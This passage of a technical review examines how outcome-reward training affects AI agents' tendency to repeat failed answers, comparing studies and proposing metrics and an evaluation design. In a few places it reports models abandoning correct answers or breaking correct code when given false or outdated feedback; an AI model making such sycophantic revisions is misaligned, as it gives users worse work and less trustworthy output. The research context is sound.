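The untrained model solved only 52.3% of these problems, so single-turn training had greatly increased success over five turns, even though repeated answers limited the benefit of the additional turns.

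UFO also helped on some subjects outside mathematics, but a model could make part of that gain without knowing more. MMLU, a general knowledge test, has four options per question, so a model that never repeated an answer would always succeed within four turns. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 75.2% on MMLU before training, 66.8% after single-turn training and 85.2% after UFO. These changes could largely reflect how often the model tried a new option. Single-turn training lowered the MMLU score of two of the five models and raised it for the other three.

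### Which parts of the method matter

Liu and colleagues varied the parts of their method separately, except for the penalty:

- **Number of turns:** training with five or ten turns gave a peak success rate more than 6% higher, in relative terms, than training with one. Ten turns brought no clear advantage over five when the test also had five.
- **Feedback message:** an explicit message gave a peak more than 8% higher than a blank prompt. Different wordings of the message worked about equally well.
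- **Reward decay:** a constant reward, a linear decline and an exponential decline led to similar success. With the exponential decline, the model used about 10% fewer attempts.
- **Penalty for repeated answers:** the share of effective answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training, but Liu and colleagues report no run without the penalty.

The increase in effective answers is weak evidence that the penalty reduces repetition. A problem solved in the first turn has only one answer, which is always new. If the count includes such problems, the share of effective answers rises as the model becomes more accurate, even if it repeats itself just as often after a failure.

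Experiments that trained models on independent answers give better evidence that such penalties work. Song and colleagues penalised each answer according to how many others in the same group of eight matched it. The number of different answers rose from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved problems and stayed at 2.3 on solved ones. Le Bronnec and colleagues added a reward for programs that the plagiarism detector JPlag rated as dissimilar. Training with this reward raised the chance of at least one success in ten attempts by an average of 19.7 points, compared with 11.5 for training on correctness alone. Neither experiment tested whether the models changed their approach after feedback.

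Repetition can also be reduced without training. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes a procedure that samples 25 answers from a model at a raised temperature and discards those the model has already tried. This helped two Llama 4 models more than raising the temperature alone.

A model can learn to change its answer without learning to judge the feedback. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested models by telling them that their answers to chemistry problems were wrong, even when the answers were right. The models abandoned 22% to 32% of their correct answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. Both kinds of change would raise a count of effective answers. In UFO, the model sees "try again" only after a wrong answer, so it never practises keeping a correct answer when the feedback is mistaken.

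### From short answers to code

Liu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and list their focus on small models as a limitation. Their tasks also differ from coding. A mathematics answer is often a single number, and the feedback "try again" contains no information about the error. A failing test usually provides some, and a coding agent can run further commands to find out more.

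The same kind of repetition occurs in code. Yen and colleagues gave four models short Python problems and let them revise failed programs. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The developers of all four models presumably used outcome rewards, so such training does not always lead to exact repetition. The comparison cannot show which differences in training caused the different repetition rates.

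The models also differed when they were told only that the program had failed, which is close to "try again". Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more problems in five attempts with this message than in five independent attempts. For Qwen3 Coder Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, the difference was at most 3.3 points. A minimal message can therefore help a model that can work out for itself why its program failed.

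Klissarov and colleagues provide the closest test of whether training on mathematics affects work on code, and their results are mixed. On competitive programming with hints from a teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.3% before the training, 32.8% after single-turn training and 37.0% after training over several turns. On a code-editing benchmark without a teacher, both kinds of training lowered the score, from 21.3% to 12.2% after single-turn training and to 18.7% after training over several turns. The scores on both benchmarks don't separate repeated edits from other errors.

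The penalty for repeated answers would need changes to work for coding agents. Comparing final answers is easy in mathematics, where 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same answer. A penalty on identical programs would miss the billing agent's reworded rounding edit, and even JPlag would not catch a new edit based on the same wrong diagnosis. A penalty on repeated commands would punish an agent for running the same test after each edit.

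## Training on whole attempts and recovery from errors

The strongest evidence that outcome rewards can reduce repetition comes from multi-turn reinforcement learning, which lets a model practise responding to its own failures. But some agents trained this way still repeat a failed action until their budget runs out.

### Three attempts with test results

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on problems from programming competitions. Each model had up to three attempts per problem. After each attempt, the harness ran the program on a small set of public tests. If any test failed, the next prompt contained the problem, all earlier programs and their test results. The run ended when the public tests passed or the third attempt was over. A larger set of private tests then helped to decide the reward:

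- +1 if the final program passed all public and private tests;
- −1 if it failed any of them;
- −0.2 for each response without valid code.

The private tests prevented the model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback. Another term discouraged the model from moving far from its starting point.

On the CodeContests test set, the larger model solved 27.5% of problems within three attempts before training and 40.1% after. The smaller model's solve rate rose from 10.5% to 16.0%. Gehring and colleagues also compared three attempts with feedback to three independent programs, of which the model could submit one. One figure in the table differs slightly because the table uses fewer runs per problem.

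| Model | Independent programs | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| 70 billion, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| 8 billion, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |

Before training, feedback helped the larger model very little and the smaller one not at all. After training, both did much better with feedback than when they wrote independent programs.

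### Larger edits and use of the feedback

The untrained models often returned the same program even though the prompt listed the tests it had failed. Gehring and colleagues compared short sequences of characters in successive programs and found that the trained models made larger edits. But a large edit can still implement the same strategy.

In one example, the trained 70-billion-parameter model changed its approach twice. The task was to find the largest remainder from dividing one number in a given range by another. The first program printed half of the upper limit and failed a test because its output was 13 instead of 12. The second tried every divisor and ran out of time. The third calculated the remainder for one well-chosen divisor and passed.

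A trained model could solve more problems because it uses the test results or because it tries more varied programs. To separate these explanations, Gehring and colleagues replaced the real test results with those of a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer errors, so they had been using the content of the feedback. But the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly, because the models still wrote varied programs with irrelevant feedback, and some were correct.

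The feedback also mattered during training. When Gehring and colleagues trained the smaller model over three attempts without showing it the test results, it solved 10.9% of the problems, compared with 16.0% when training included those results.

Single-turn training did not make the models worse at using feedback. The share of problems solved in three attempts rose after training, from 27.5% to 32.9% for the larger model and from 10.5% to 10.9% for the smaller one. These scores only measure solved problems, so they don't rule out the increase in repeated answers seen in mathematics.

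Reinforcement learning may also make outputs less varied. When the larger model could write 100 programs per problem and submit ten, training raised its success rate only from 50.3% to 54.5%, and Gehring and colleagues interpret this smaller gain as evidence of reduced diversity. Separate runs may therefore have become more alike, even though successive programs within a run became more different. The evidence is indirect, because 100 programs also give the untrained model many chances to solve each problem.

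### Why a final reward can favour switching

RLEF's reward does not penalise repetition, but a repeated program uses up an attempt. Suppose a program has failed and the model has two attempts left. Each new program has a 20% chance of passing, and the failed program cannot pass. Trying two new programs gives a 36% chance of success (1 − 0.8²), for an expected reward of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. Repeating the failed program and then trying a new one gives a 20% chance and an expected reward of −0.60. Over many runs, training should therefore favour new programs, even though it occasionally reinforces a repeat when a later attempt in the same run succeeds.

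This pressure weakens as the budget grows. With ten attempts left, one wasted attempt lowers the chance of success only from 89% to 87%, and the expected reward by 0.05 instead of 0.32. An agent with a long budget can still succeed after a few useless steps, so a final reward only weakly discourages each one.

### Recovery from planted errors

Multi-turn training could improve the first attempt, the response to errors, or both. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after multi-turn training on programming problems with up to ten submissions. They took intermediate points from both versions' runs, had each version write 16 possible next programs from every point, and scored each program by the share of unit tests it passed. The trained version had the higher average score at only 46.8% of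 these points.

To plant errors, the researchers then had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, modify the current program, and they kept the result if it passed fewer tests than before. From these error states, the trained version wrote the better next program in 67.3% of cases. When both versions continued to the end, the trained one succeeded in 38.5% of cases and the untrained one in 22.9%. There was a similar contrast in a grid-navigation game, where the trained version chose better moves in 42.8% of ordinary states and 65.7% of states after a bad move.

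This is good evidence of better recovery, but only from errors that another model introduced. A perseverating agent has to give up its own diagnosis, whereas here the agent may only have had to undo another model's mistake. The trained version had no advantage at the ordinary coding points, which suggests that this difference matters. Many of those points probably followed one of the models' own failed programs, because a run normally continues only after a submission has failed.

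Zhu and colleagues also collected 191 real errors in tool calls, 91 from the trained version's runs and 100 from the untrained version's. The trained version corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, and the untrained version corrected 27.2%. In one case, the trained version removed an unsupported argument instead of sending the same call again. This test comes closer to measuring recovery from an agent's own failures, although about half the errors each version faced came from the other version, and only the next action counted.

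The gains depended on having enough turns. With all ten turns, the trained version solved 59.0% of the programming problems in at least one of eight runs, compared with 48.3% for the untrained version. With a quarter of the turns, the trained version solved 29.2% and the untrained version 34.0%. During training, the final reward rose while the quality of individual programs fell. This fits the calculation above, since a poor program does little harm when many attempts remain.

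Zhu and colleagues therefore varied the turn limit during training and told the model how many turns it had. The resulting model solved 38.1% of the problems with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all ten. A wasted attempt uses up a larger share of a tighter limit, so this method might also reduce repetition, but they did not measure repetition.

### Retrying whole software issues

In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested recovery on a task much closer to everyday coding work. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to fix bugs in complete repositories and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Each attempt allowed up to 100 tool interactions and ended when the agent submitted a patch (a set of code edits).

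One version of the model received ordinary multi-turn GRPO training, in which each attempt started with no information about the others. The other version, FC-SWE, was also trained to recover from failed attempts. After a failed patch, the harness restored the original repository and started a second attempt with the failed patch and test output in the prompt. The table shows the share of initially failed issues that each version solved on a second attempt.

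| Training | Second attempt with failure record | Fresh second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| GRPO | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| FC-SWE | 19.0% | 17.0% |

GRPO improved second attempts both with and without a record of the earlier failure, but the agent still did better without the record. Practice with tool errors within an attempt had not taught it to make good use of a rejected patch. After recovery training, the agent did better with the record than without it.

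The reversal is promising but small. FC-SWE solved about 17 more issues with the record than without it, out of roughly 875 failures pooled over three evaluations of one trained model. Its 19.0% recovery rate is also barely above the GRPO model's 18.6% with fresh attempts. However, FC-SWE solved more issues on the first attempt (41.7% against 38.9%), so the issues left for its second attempt may have been harder.

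Liufu and colleagues also varied the information FC-SWE received for its second attempt. Given only the failed patch, it recovered in 15.7% of cases, less often than with no record of the first attempt. Adding the test output raised the rate to 19.0%. The lower rate with the patch alone is consistent with the copying that Gumaan measured, and the gain from the test output suggests that the model used information about why the patch had failed.

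In another comparison, a model practised second attempts without a record of the first. When it later received a failure record, it recovered in only 12.6% of cases. Extra attempts during training were not enough, and the agent seems to have needed practice with the failure itself. The evaluations count solved issues, so they do not show whether a successful second patch used a new diagnosis or a better version of the old one. They also give the agent output from the benchmark's own tests, which a developer's agent would not normally have.

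### Loops that remain after training

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe trained agents that still get stuck in loops. Their agents work in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. One agent repeated an invalid action and got the same failure message until it ran out of steps. Another moved back and forth between a fridge and a microwave without completing its task.

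In a third case, an agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. It picked up the mug, then repeatedly tried to go to where it already was. The simulator returned "Nothing happens." in 31 of the 50 steps, and the agent never cooled the mug. This looks more like perseveration than a low success rate would, because the agent received explicit negative feedback after each attempt.

In *T2PO*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in the same two environments. Their agents sometimes left the path to a solution early and spent the rest of the run on repetitive, unproductive turns. Wang and colleagues call this "hesitation" and argue that it also causes training to collapse, because so many of the recorded turns contain little useful information.

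Their method detects hesitation by combining two measures of the model's certainty about each token into one value per turn. If this value hardly changes from one turn to the next, the training program discards the new turn and generates another, up to a set number of times. An agent based on Qwen3-4B completed 81.6% of WebShop tasks with the full method and 63.7% without this resampling. The full method also needed about 25% fewer turns during training than the method it was compared with.

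The improvement suggests that unproductive turns do harm, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often agents repeated actions. Uncertainty is also an imperfect sign of repetition, because an agent may be equally certain about two different actions, or become more certain each time it repeats the same one.

### When every run in a group fails

A final reward has to teach a model which of its many actions helped, a problem that researchers call credit assignment. GRPO handles it by comparing several runs at the same task. In its usual form, run i receives the training signal

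Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where Rᵢ is the reward of the run and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Every token in the run gets this signal.

Suppose eight runs work on the billing bug, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful run gets a signal of about +2.65, and each failed run gets about −0.38. A failed run that moved on from the rounding to the settings file but mistyped the tax rate gets the same −0.38 as a run that kept working on the rounding.

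If all eight runs fail, every signal is 0, just as for a group of wrong single answers. (A tiny constant added to the denominator avoids division by zero.) Training then doesn't favor runs that switched strategy over runs that repeated a failed one. This happens most often on the tasks that are hardest for the model, where it most needs to change strategy. Some training methods discard such groups.

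RLEF uses a different algorithm, PPO, in which a second network predicts the final reward before each response. If this network predicts −0.4 after a failed program and the run then ends at −1, the next program gets a signal of −0.6 (ignoring the term that keeps the model close to its original version). The model can therefore learn from a failure even when no run succeeds. But if both runs end in failure, a sensible change of strategy and a useless repeat from the same point still get the same signal.

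Recovery attempts can supply some of the missing contrast. If all eight first patches fail in FC-SWE but one second attempt succeeds, training makes that recovery more probable. If no second attempt succeeds, the group still provides no contrast. Liufu and colleagues give each attempt its own reward, so a failure followed by a success scores 0 and 1. In a variant that scored both attempts 1 because the second had succeeded, recovery fell from 20.4% to 17.7%. The drop is consistent with the danger of rewarding a failed attempt for a later success, though the comparison used only one evaluation.

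GiGPO, an extension of GRPO, makes a finer comparison when different runs reach the same state, by comparing the actions they took from it. This works well in a small simulated world where many runs pass through the same room. In programming, two runs rarely produce exactly the same program and history, and Zhu and colleagues found that GiGPO did not consistently improve individual steps on programming tasks.

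### A penalty for observations already seen

Dupty and colleagues add a signal that does not depend on success. After each action, the training program compares the new observation with all earlier observations in the run:

- if the text has appeared before, the agent loses γ;
- if the text is new, nothing changes.

They set γ to 1/40 of the reward for success. In the mug example, the first "Nothing happens." would incur no penalty, but the other 30 would together subtract 30/40, or 0.75, of the success reward. A failed run with fewer repeated observations would be penalized less, so the penalty can distinguish between failures that receive the same final reward.

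Their clearest test compared two agents that both started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and differed only in the penalty. The table gives the results in familiar ALFWorld scenes after 100 training steps.

| Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Repeated observations | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Invalid actions after the first, per run | 9.87 | 4.65 |
| Exact repeats, as a share of invalid actions | 62.5% | 55.4% |
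| Next action valid after an invalid one | 47.2% | 59.9% |

The penalty reduced both repetition and the number of invalid actions, but more than half of the remaining invalid actions were still exact repeats. Each setting had only one training run.

For the agent without the penalty, repeated observations also fell, from 69.6% around step 25 to 56.9% around step 100, so the task reward alone seems to have reduced repetition somewhat. But the agent revisited places about as often as before (67.4% and 68.9%).

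After longer training, Dupty and colleagues compared their agent with one trained by GiGPO. They counted a step as repetitive if its action or observation had occurred before. In ALFWorld, such steps fell from 45.31% with GiGPO to 11.53% with the penalty, and invalid actions fell from 4.08% to 2.79%. In WebShop, repetitive steps fell only from 43.25% to 40.83%. Some of the remaining repetition may be useful, since returning to a list of results counts as a repetitive step.

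The comparison with GiGPO is weaker evidence than the controlled test because the two agents also used different training algorithms. The size of the difference between them also depends on the evaluation. In another set of ALFWorld runs, repeated observations made up 16.7% of steps for GiGPO and 8.7% for the penalised agent. In those runs, 19 of GiGPO's 37 invalid actions exactly repeated an earlier failed action, compared with 10 of 41 for the penalised agent.

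In unfamiliar scenes, the penalised agent completed more tasks (94.5% against 82.8%) but less often followed an invalid action with a valid one (64.6% against 78.1%). Avoiding repetition over a whole run is therefore different from recovering immediately after an error.

### When the penalty would punish a useful test

Dupty and colleagues did not test the penalty on coding agents. In ALFWorld, each situation has a standard description, so repeated text is a fairly good sign that nothing has changed. Test output is less reliable:

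| Action | Output seen before? | Penalty? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an edit, check that another feature still works | Yes, all tests pass again | Yes | Yes |
| Test a new diagnosis that turns out to be wrong | Yes, the same test fails | Yes | Often |
| Rerun a test because its output was cut off | No, more text appears | No | Yes |
| Rerun a test on unchanged code | No, only the reported running time differs | No | Usually not |

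The penalty's second problem also occurs in ALFWorld. Every invalid action there returns "Nothing happens.", so a sensible new attempt that fails is penalized as much as an exact repeat. The billing agent could likewise try a second way of rounding or try changing the currency for the first time, and receive the same penalty for either if the total stayed at 19.97.

A rule for coding agents could instead depend on whether the code has changed. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* counts a test run as wasteful only if it repeats the same tests with no edit in between. This occurred in 49.67% to 83.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. Some agents were stuck, and kept reconsidering the same diagnosis and rerunning tests when they already had enough information. Others needed the rerun to recover output that had been cut off or not captured. A penalty based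 only on unchanged code would also punish these necessary reruns.

A penalty that applied only when the code, the command and the output were all unchanged would not apply to checks after an edit or reruns that reveal more text. It would still punish an agent for calling a sandbox a second time when the sandbox fails twice and then recovers. Like a penalty on identical programs, it would also miss the billing agent's second rounding edit.

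A small penalty need not stop an agent from testing. If each penalty is 1/40 of the success reward, four useful checks with familiar output lose the agent a tenth of that reward, far less than it gains if they lead to a correct fix. The risk is greater on tasks where every run fails, because the runs' rewards then differ mainly by the penalty, and training can favour runs that tested less. In ALFWorld and WebShop, a penalty of 1/10 made training unstable, while one of 1/100 did no better than no penalty.

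## What the tests measure and how to measure strategy switching

The seven cases use different definitions of a repeat, so their rates are not comparable. An agent that resubmits an identical program and a patient who keeps sorting by colour both perseverate, but a test designed to detect one could miss the other.

| Case | What counts as the same action | Feedback | Comparison | What the measure misses |
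|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting in people | The same sorting rule, even with a different card | "Correct" or "incorrect", always accurate | Healthy people, or the same patients before surgery | Whether a person can think of a rule that the cards do not show |
| Ye's tool switching | The same group of tools | A bare failure message | The same session continued without a shift | The order of calls, which could separate checking from habit |
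| Runs annotated by Zhao and colleagues | Essentially the same unsuccessful strategy, judged in hindsight | Whatever the terminal printed | None for repetition | Repetition in runs that succeeded |
| Failure records in Gumaan's experiment | Identical text | An error message | The same context before the attempt, or with a neutral message | A reworded call or a new edit based on the same idea |
| Blocked tasks in *Knowing When to Stop* | Any call after sufficient evidence; for one fault, identical calls | Errors from a broken environment | The same task with a tool for asking for help | Whether the agent changed strategy |
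| "Try again" after single-answer training | The same final answer | "Try again" | The model before training | Whether a new answer comes from the same flawed working |
| RLEF's three attempts | Overlapping character sequences in successive programs | Results of public tests | Independent programs, or test results from an unrelated problem | Whether a large edit keeps the old strategy |

Researchers can score strategies automatically in card-sorting and tool-switching tests because the experimenter supplies the strategies. With open-ended code, they have to compare texts or rely on judgement.

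### One log, several scores

Suppose the billing agent makes seven attempts. Strategy A treats the problem as a rounding error, B as a wrong currency conversion and C as an outdated tax rate. The first six attempts fail, so the agent has six chances to respond to a failure.

| Attempt | Strategy | Text of the edit | Exact repeat | Same strategy as the last attempt | Any strategy that has failed |
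|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | New | | | |
| 2 | A | New | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | A | Copy of attempt 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | B | New | No | No | No |
| 5 | B | New | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | A | New | No | No | Yes |
| 7 | C | New | No | No | No |
| Rate | | | 1/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 |

The same run therefore has a repetition rate of 17%, 50% or 67%. Other measures from earlier sections widen the range of scores. A rule that flags three identical actions in a row finds nothing. A count of effective answers gives 6 out of 7 if it compares texts and 3 out of 7 if it compares strategies. The agent edits and tests again after 100% of failures. The strict definition of a perseverative error does not apply, because it requires a strategy that used to succeed, and neither A nor B ever worked.

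### The feedback-blind baseline

A repetition rate of 50% may be high or low, depending on how often the model would choose the same strategy anyway. Suppose a model ignores feedback and, on every attempt, picks strategy A, B or C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It repeats its last strategy with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, the collision probability from the section on single answers.

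This 46% is the feedback-blind baseline. A repetition rate below it suggests that the model uses the feedback, and a rate near it suggests that the model ignores the feedback. If the rate is above the baseline, the failed attempt seems to make the model more likely to choose the same action again, as in Gumaan's probability test.

The baseline for a particular log should also reflect which strategies failed. In the log above, A had just failed on four of the six chances and B on two. A model that ignored feedback would repeat A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, so its expected repeat rate is (4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3)/6, or 50%. The agent's rate is also 50%, so its immediate repeats are no evidence that it used the feedback.

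Each measure needs its own baseline. For returns to any failed strategy, the baseline is 75%, the average of the model's 0.6 probability of choosing A on the first three chances and its 0.9 probability of choosing either A or B on the last three. The agent's rate of 67% is slightly lower. Six chances are far too few to interpret either comparison, since the 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 6 is about 12% to 88%.

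A real model's probabilities are unknown, but a researcher can estimate them by sampling. After a failure, the researcher restores the files and context to their state before the failed attempt and lets the model try again from there, say 100 times. If 60 of these attempts use the strategy that failed, its baseline probability is about 60%. The researcher then samples another 100 attempts with the failure included in the context. If 30 of those use the failed strategy, including the failure has halved the estimated probability.

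Both sets of samples need the same temperature. Under greedy decoding, the baseline is near 100%, and Gumaan's test with deleted failures comes close to measuring this baseline.

A rate near the baseline can also mean that the effects of copying and the error message cancel out. A third set of samples, with a neutral message like Gumaan's, can separate the two effects. The neutral message should be as long as the real one. When Gumaan padded the neutral message to equal length, the effect attributed to the error's meaning shrank from 2.84 to 2.43 nats, so a small part of it had come from text length.

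### Labelling strategies

The sampling method works only if someone can tell which attempts share a strategy. The simplest way to label attempts is to parse them. Gumaan's program reads each call and sorts its named arguments, so two calls that differ only in argument order or spacing count as the same. In that experiment, the repeat rate corrected this way equalled the exact rate under every harness. The check reliably matches such calls, but it would label the billing agent's two ways of rounding as different strategies.

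A program can also compare the structure of code. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) tested such comparisons on pairs of correct C++ solutions to the same problem, using the majority verdict of six language models as the reference. It reports the AUC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a pair with different algorithms as less alike than a pair with similar ones; guessing gives 0.5. Comparing graphs of how data and control flow through each program scored 0.657 on random pairs, but only 0.577 on a larger set with more borderline cases. A model that turns code into a list of numbers for comparison scored 0.709 and 0.686 on the same two sets, and further training on labelled pairs raised the second score to 0.727. At these scores, all the methods would mislabel many attempts.

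Language model judges agreed better with each other, with an AUC of about 0.85. They ranked the pairs in similar orders but disagreed on how different two programs must be to count as distinct. This is a problem for measuring perseveration, because a judge that more readily treats two attempts as the same will report more repeats from the same log. The judge's instructions should therefore define what counts as a change of strategy. For example, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for tracing errors through agents' runs, credits an agent faced with a broken environment for switching to a "materially different" strategy, and withdraws the credit if the agent later retries the same source.

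LLM judges do well on easier labels. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify the purpose of agents' actions and the stage at which runs failed. The model agreed with human annotators with a Cohen's kappa of 0.858 to 0.980, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But two edits can have the same purpose, such as fixing the bug, and still rest on different diagnoses.

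People also find it hard to compare strategies. In a study that Jangra and Muresan cite, annotators' kappa fell from 0.58 to 0.25 as the programs' texts became less similar, so agreement was worst where exact matching is least useful. Zhao and colleagues' two annotators agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 on the main labels, but both started from the same model-written draft, which may have made their answers more alike.

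A shared definition seems to help raters agree on what counts as perseveration. In *Correlating natural language processing and automated speech analysis with clinician assessment* (Yeung, Iaboni and colleagues, 2021), five clinicians agreed on criteria and then rated perseveration in 30 speech recordings. Their agreement was high (intraclass correlation 0.88), although they re-rated the few items on which they had differed most. An automatic measure of repeated words correlated with their ratings, but it would miss a speaker who stays on one topic in new words, much as exact matching misses a failed fix that an agent retries in a different form.

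### Automatic loop rules

Simple rules do not need labels, but they do not measure strategy switching. The two loop rules from the first section come from a January 2026 exercise by government AI institutes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied them to two unnamed models working on hacking puzzles.

| Rule | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Same tool and arguments for three or more turns in a row | 28.9% of runs | 12.4% of runs |
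| More than 75% overlap between consecutive reasoning steps | 55.3% of runs | 3.6% of runs |

Model E looks about twice as repetitive under the first rule and fifteen times as repetitive under the second, so the size of the difference depends largely on the rule.

Neither rule checks whether anything failed. In one flagged run, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. If this was a command in a text game, each repeat may have moved the player to a new place. In another, the agent repeated its reasoning while trying to stop. It twice wrote that it was giving up because the system did not respond, and twice called the tool for giving up.

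Text overlap is measured with the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both texts. Two ten-line scripts with eight lines in common contain 12 distinct lines, so their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. A 75% rule would not flag them, but they would count as nearly identical under the 60% rule in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*. The researchers chose 60% after inspecting 20 pairs for each agent setup, because lower values often matched boilerplate code. The rule ignores scripts shorter than five lines, so it would exclude the billing agent's one-line edits.

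### When a failed edit leaves the strategy standing

An edit can fail even when the diagnosis behind it is right. *ReTerm* (2026), a method for training terminal agents to recover, has annotators separate planning errors, such as a wrong overall approach, from defects in the code. A measure of perseveration needs to make the same distinction.

An example with invented probabilities shows how much this matters for the log. Suppose the agent starts with good reason to give diagnosis A an 80% chance of being right, and B and C 10% each. A new edit based on the right diagnosis passes 60% of the time, and an edit based on a wrong one never passes. By Bayes' rule, the first failure lowers the probability of A to 0.8 × 0.4/(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2), or 62%, so a new edit based on A is still the best choice.

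After the second failure, the probability of A is 39%, and B and C are at 30% each. Another new edit based on A would be reasonable, but attempt 3 repeats attempt 2 exactly, so it cannot pass and provides no new evidence. After B fails on attempt 4, its probability falls to 15%, so trying it again on attempt 5 is a poor choice. Before attempt 6, A is at 52%, C at 41% and B at 7%, so returning to A is the best choice.

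Of the four returns to a failed strategy, attempts 2 and 6 were sensible and attempts 3 and 5 were not. Counting returns doesn't distinguish the two kinds, and counting exact repeats finds only attempt 3. In an ordinary log, nobody knows the probabilities. A researcher who designs the tasks can avoid this problem by making the feedback decisive. For example, the test output could show that `line_total` already returns the exact value, which would rule out a rounding error in that function.

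### Scoring needless switches

If a test penalises only repetition, an agent can get a perfect score by changing its approach after every message. The test must therefore also include cases where the agent should keep its current approach.

In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B revise each of 30 short Python programs three times, even if it was already correct. They ran this five times per program and gave the model current test results before each revision. The program was correct in 82.0% of runs after the first revision and in 67.3% after the second. By the end, 16.0% of runs had produced a correct program and then lost it. A score that counts a run as solved if any version passes would have risen from 82.0% to 85.3%.

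Feedback determines which of these runs reach a correct program, so the runs do not show how different feedback affects a correct program. Gao and colleagues therefore froze one wrong and one correct program for each of 27 problems and gave models different feedback on the same program. Models could return the code unchanged. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's results, out of 135 trials in each cell.

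| Feedback | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Current test results | 120 | 4 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 119 | 17 |
| Message that feedback is unavailable | 126 | 10 |
| Test results from the earlier, wrong program | Not tested | 34 |

Current results and neutral text led to almost the same number of repairs, but neutral text led to four times as many broken programs. A test that used only wrong programs would not have shown this difference.

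If a share q of programs is already correct, α is the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program and β the chance that it breaks a correct one, then another revision changes the share of correct programs by

(1 − q)α − qβ.

The change is negative when q exceeds α/(α + β). This threshold is 0.89/(0.89 + 0.03), or 97%, with current results and about 88% with the neutral text. These values apply to problems that a model had already repaired, so α would probably be lower on harder ones.

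With current results, the 14B model changed the code in 47.4% of trials that started from a correct program but broke only 3.0% of those programs, so most of its changes were harmless. The smaller model's five losses under this condition all occurred on one problem, where it replied that it was done and supplied no code, so they don't show strategy switching. The scoring treated this reply as an invalid repair, but a fair test must accept "no change" as an answer.

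Outdated feedback can also make an agent look perseverative. One program had to encrypt text by shifting letters 4 places. After the 7B model received test results from an older version that shifted them 12 places, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs. In a log, this would look like a return to a failed edit, but the model was following test results that no longer described its code.

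The denominator for needless switches should include only cases where keeping the work was right, just as set-loss errors in card sorting are possible only after positive feedback. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for "false reversals" in code review, counting only requirements that the code met and that the model had initially judged as met.

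Measuring variety in general cannot replace such a score. When Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of different tool messages rose by about 142%, but the model's average score fell by about 39%.

### A test before and after outcome-reward training

To test whether outcome rewards cause perseveration, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same coding problems for equally long. One copy would receive single-turn training and the other multi-turn training, both with a reward only for passing all tests. Researchers would then run the original model and both copies in the same harness, with the same temperature and budget.

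The test needs about 200 repair tasks, each with a plausible wrong diagnosis and a known true cause. For every task, the researchers save the files and the context at four points:

| Saved point | Evidence | Best next step | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | Test output rules it out | Change the diagnosis | Perseveration |
| Right diagnosis, faulty edit | An error points to a slip in the code | Correct the edit | Needless switch |
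| Temporary fault | A tool reports that it is briefly unavailable | Repeat the command | Failure to retry |
| Correct repair | Current tests pass, and the user asks for a final check | Leave the code alone | Needless edit |

An agent that always switches fails on the last three, and an agent that never switches fails on the first.

Every version of the model would make 20 next attempts from each wrong diagnosis in each of three contexts: with the failure shown, with a neutral message in its place, and with the failed attempt removed and the files restored. Some of the saved failures should come from a different model, so that all versions face identical errors. Others should come from each version's own runs, because a model may be less likely to abandon its own diagnosis. The researchers should report the two groups separately. They should also let a sample of runs continue to the end of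 the budget, since one attempt does not show whether an agent recovers later.

Because the researchers write the tasks, they can list the likely diagnoses in advance. A program can match most attempts to a diagnosis by checking which function or setting they change. Two people who do not know which version made an attempt can label the rest. If a language model helps with the labeling, the researchers must check its accuracy separately for each version. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared three model judges on the work of 35 coding agents. On the same tasks, the judges tended to accept more failed patches from agents with higher overall success rates. A similar bias in strategy labels could make training appear to change perseveration when only the judge's error rate had changed.

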